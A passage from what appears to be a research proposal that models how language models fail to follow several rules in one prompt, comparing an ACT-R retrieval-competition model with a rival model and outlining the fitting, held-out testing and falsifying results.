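| Execution difficulty | Small drop | Drop that remains when the rules are repeated | Little effect | Near miss | Yes |
| Competing habit | Little change | Little change | Small gain | The model's usual ending | Yes |
| Recall without action | Drop | No further drop | Same effect, if any, in both arrangements | Omission | Yes, even when omitted |

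The last row assumes that rules compete for control of the output, as goal neglect research suggests, and that the total number of rules matters more than their triggers.

### Fitting the two models

In ACT-R, the last section is a cue whose strength falls with the logarithm of the number of rules attached to it. The inserted label is a second cue that belongs to the target alone. If the two cues share the weight equally, the label halves the cost of sharing the section and has no effect when the target has the section to itself. A simple version of the model is

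log-odds(target met) = aᵣ − m ln(n) − k (1 − c/2) ln(f)

where n is the number of rules, f the number about the last section, and c is 1 with the cue and 0 without it. The solo tests fix aᵣ for each rule, which leaves m (the cost of a longer list) and k (the cost of sharing a trigger) to be fitted. ACT-R doesn't supply the m term in this form. It stands in for the weight that the rest of the list takes up.

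For example, suppose the model follows a rule 95% of the time when it is the only rule in the prompt, with m = 0.2 and k = 1. In a prompt with four rules, the model should follow that rule 94% of the time when it is the only rule in its section, 78% when it shares the section, and 88% when it shares the section but gets the cue.

The rival model assumes that conditions fail independently. In its purest form, each rule would keep its solo rate in every prompt, but earlier experiments have already ruled that out. A fairer rival lets longer lists lower every rate and lets the cue help equally everywhere:

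log-odds(target met) = aᵣ − m ln(n) + g c

Both models have two parameters to fit. The rival model will be hard to outperform, because the number of instructions alone predicts joint rates well. Kutomanov reports that in *When Instructions Multiply*, a model with only that input predicted joint rates to within about 10%, even for combinations of instructions it had not been fitted to.

The experimenter would fit both models to three quarters of the prompts and test them on the rest, holding out whole rules and topics so that neither model can benefit from having been fitted to a similar letter. Each model's score on a prompt is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it gave an 80% chance that the language model would meet the rule, it scores −0.22 when the rule is met and −1.61 when it isn't, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A small extra set of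 prompts with two rules about the last section would test the shape of the curve, because ACT-R predicts that their log-odds will be exactly halfway between those for one rule and those for four.

A second version could use Kutomanov's word replacements to avoid any crowding. Four rules could share the trigger "lake", which would become "stone" after "red", "chair" after "blue", and so on. Only one rule would apply at a time, and each occurrence would have one right answer at a known place. The text would be meaningless, so researchers would still need to confirm a positive result in ordinary letters.

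### Results that would count against retrieval competition

The clearest result would be that the model follows the target rule equally often whether or not that rule shares the last section with others. This would be convincing only if the confidence interval excluded a drop of more than a few percentage points and the model failed often enough for a drop to be visible. The strongest current models might follow all eight rules almost every time, so the experimenter might need longer lists or a weaker model.

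The account would also be less plausible if a cue naming the rule worked no better than the neutral note, or if the cue helped just as much when no other rule shared the section. The latter would suggest that the cue adds emphasis rather than helping the model choose between competing rules. If sharing the section lowered compliance, but repeating the rules in full at the pause didn't restore it, crowding would be the better explanation.

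Retrieval competition would explain little if the model restated omitted rules as reliably as the ones it followed, and if sharing a section made no difference to compliance or restatement. It would also explain little if the rival model predicted the held-out prompts at least as well. Correct restatements alone would not refute it, because the question in the copy is a cue.
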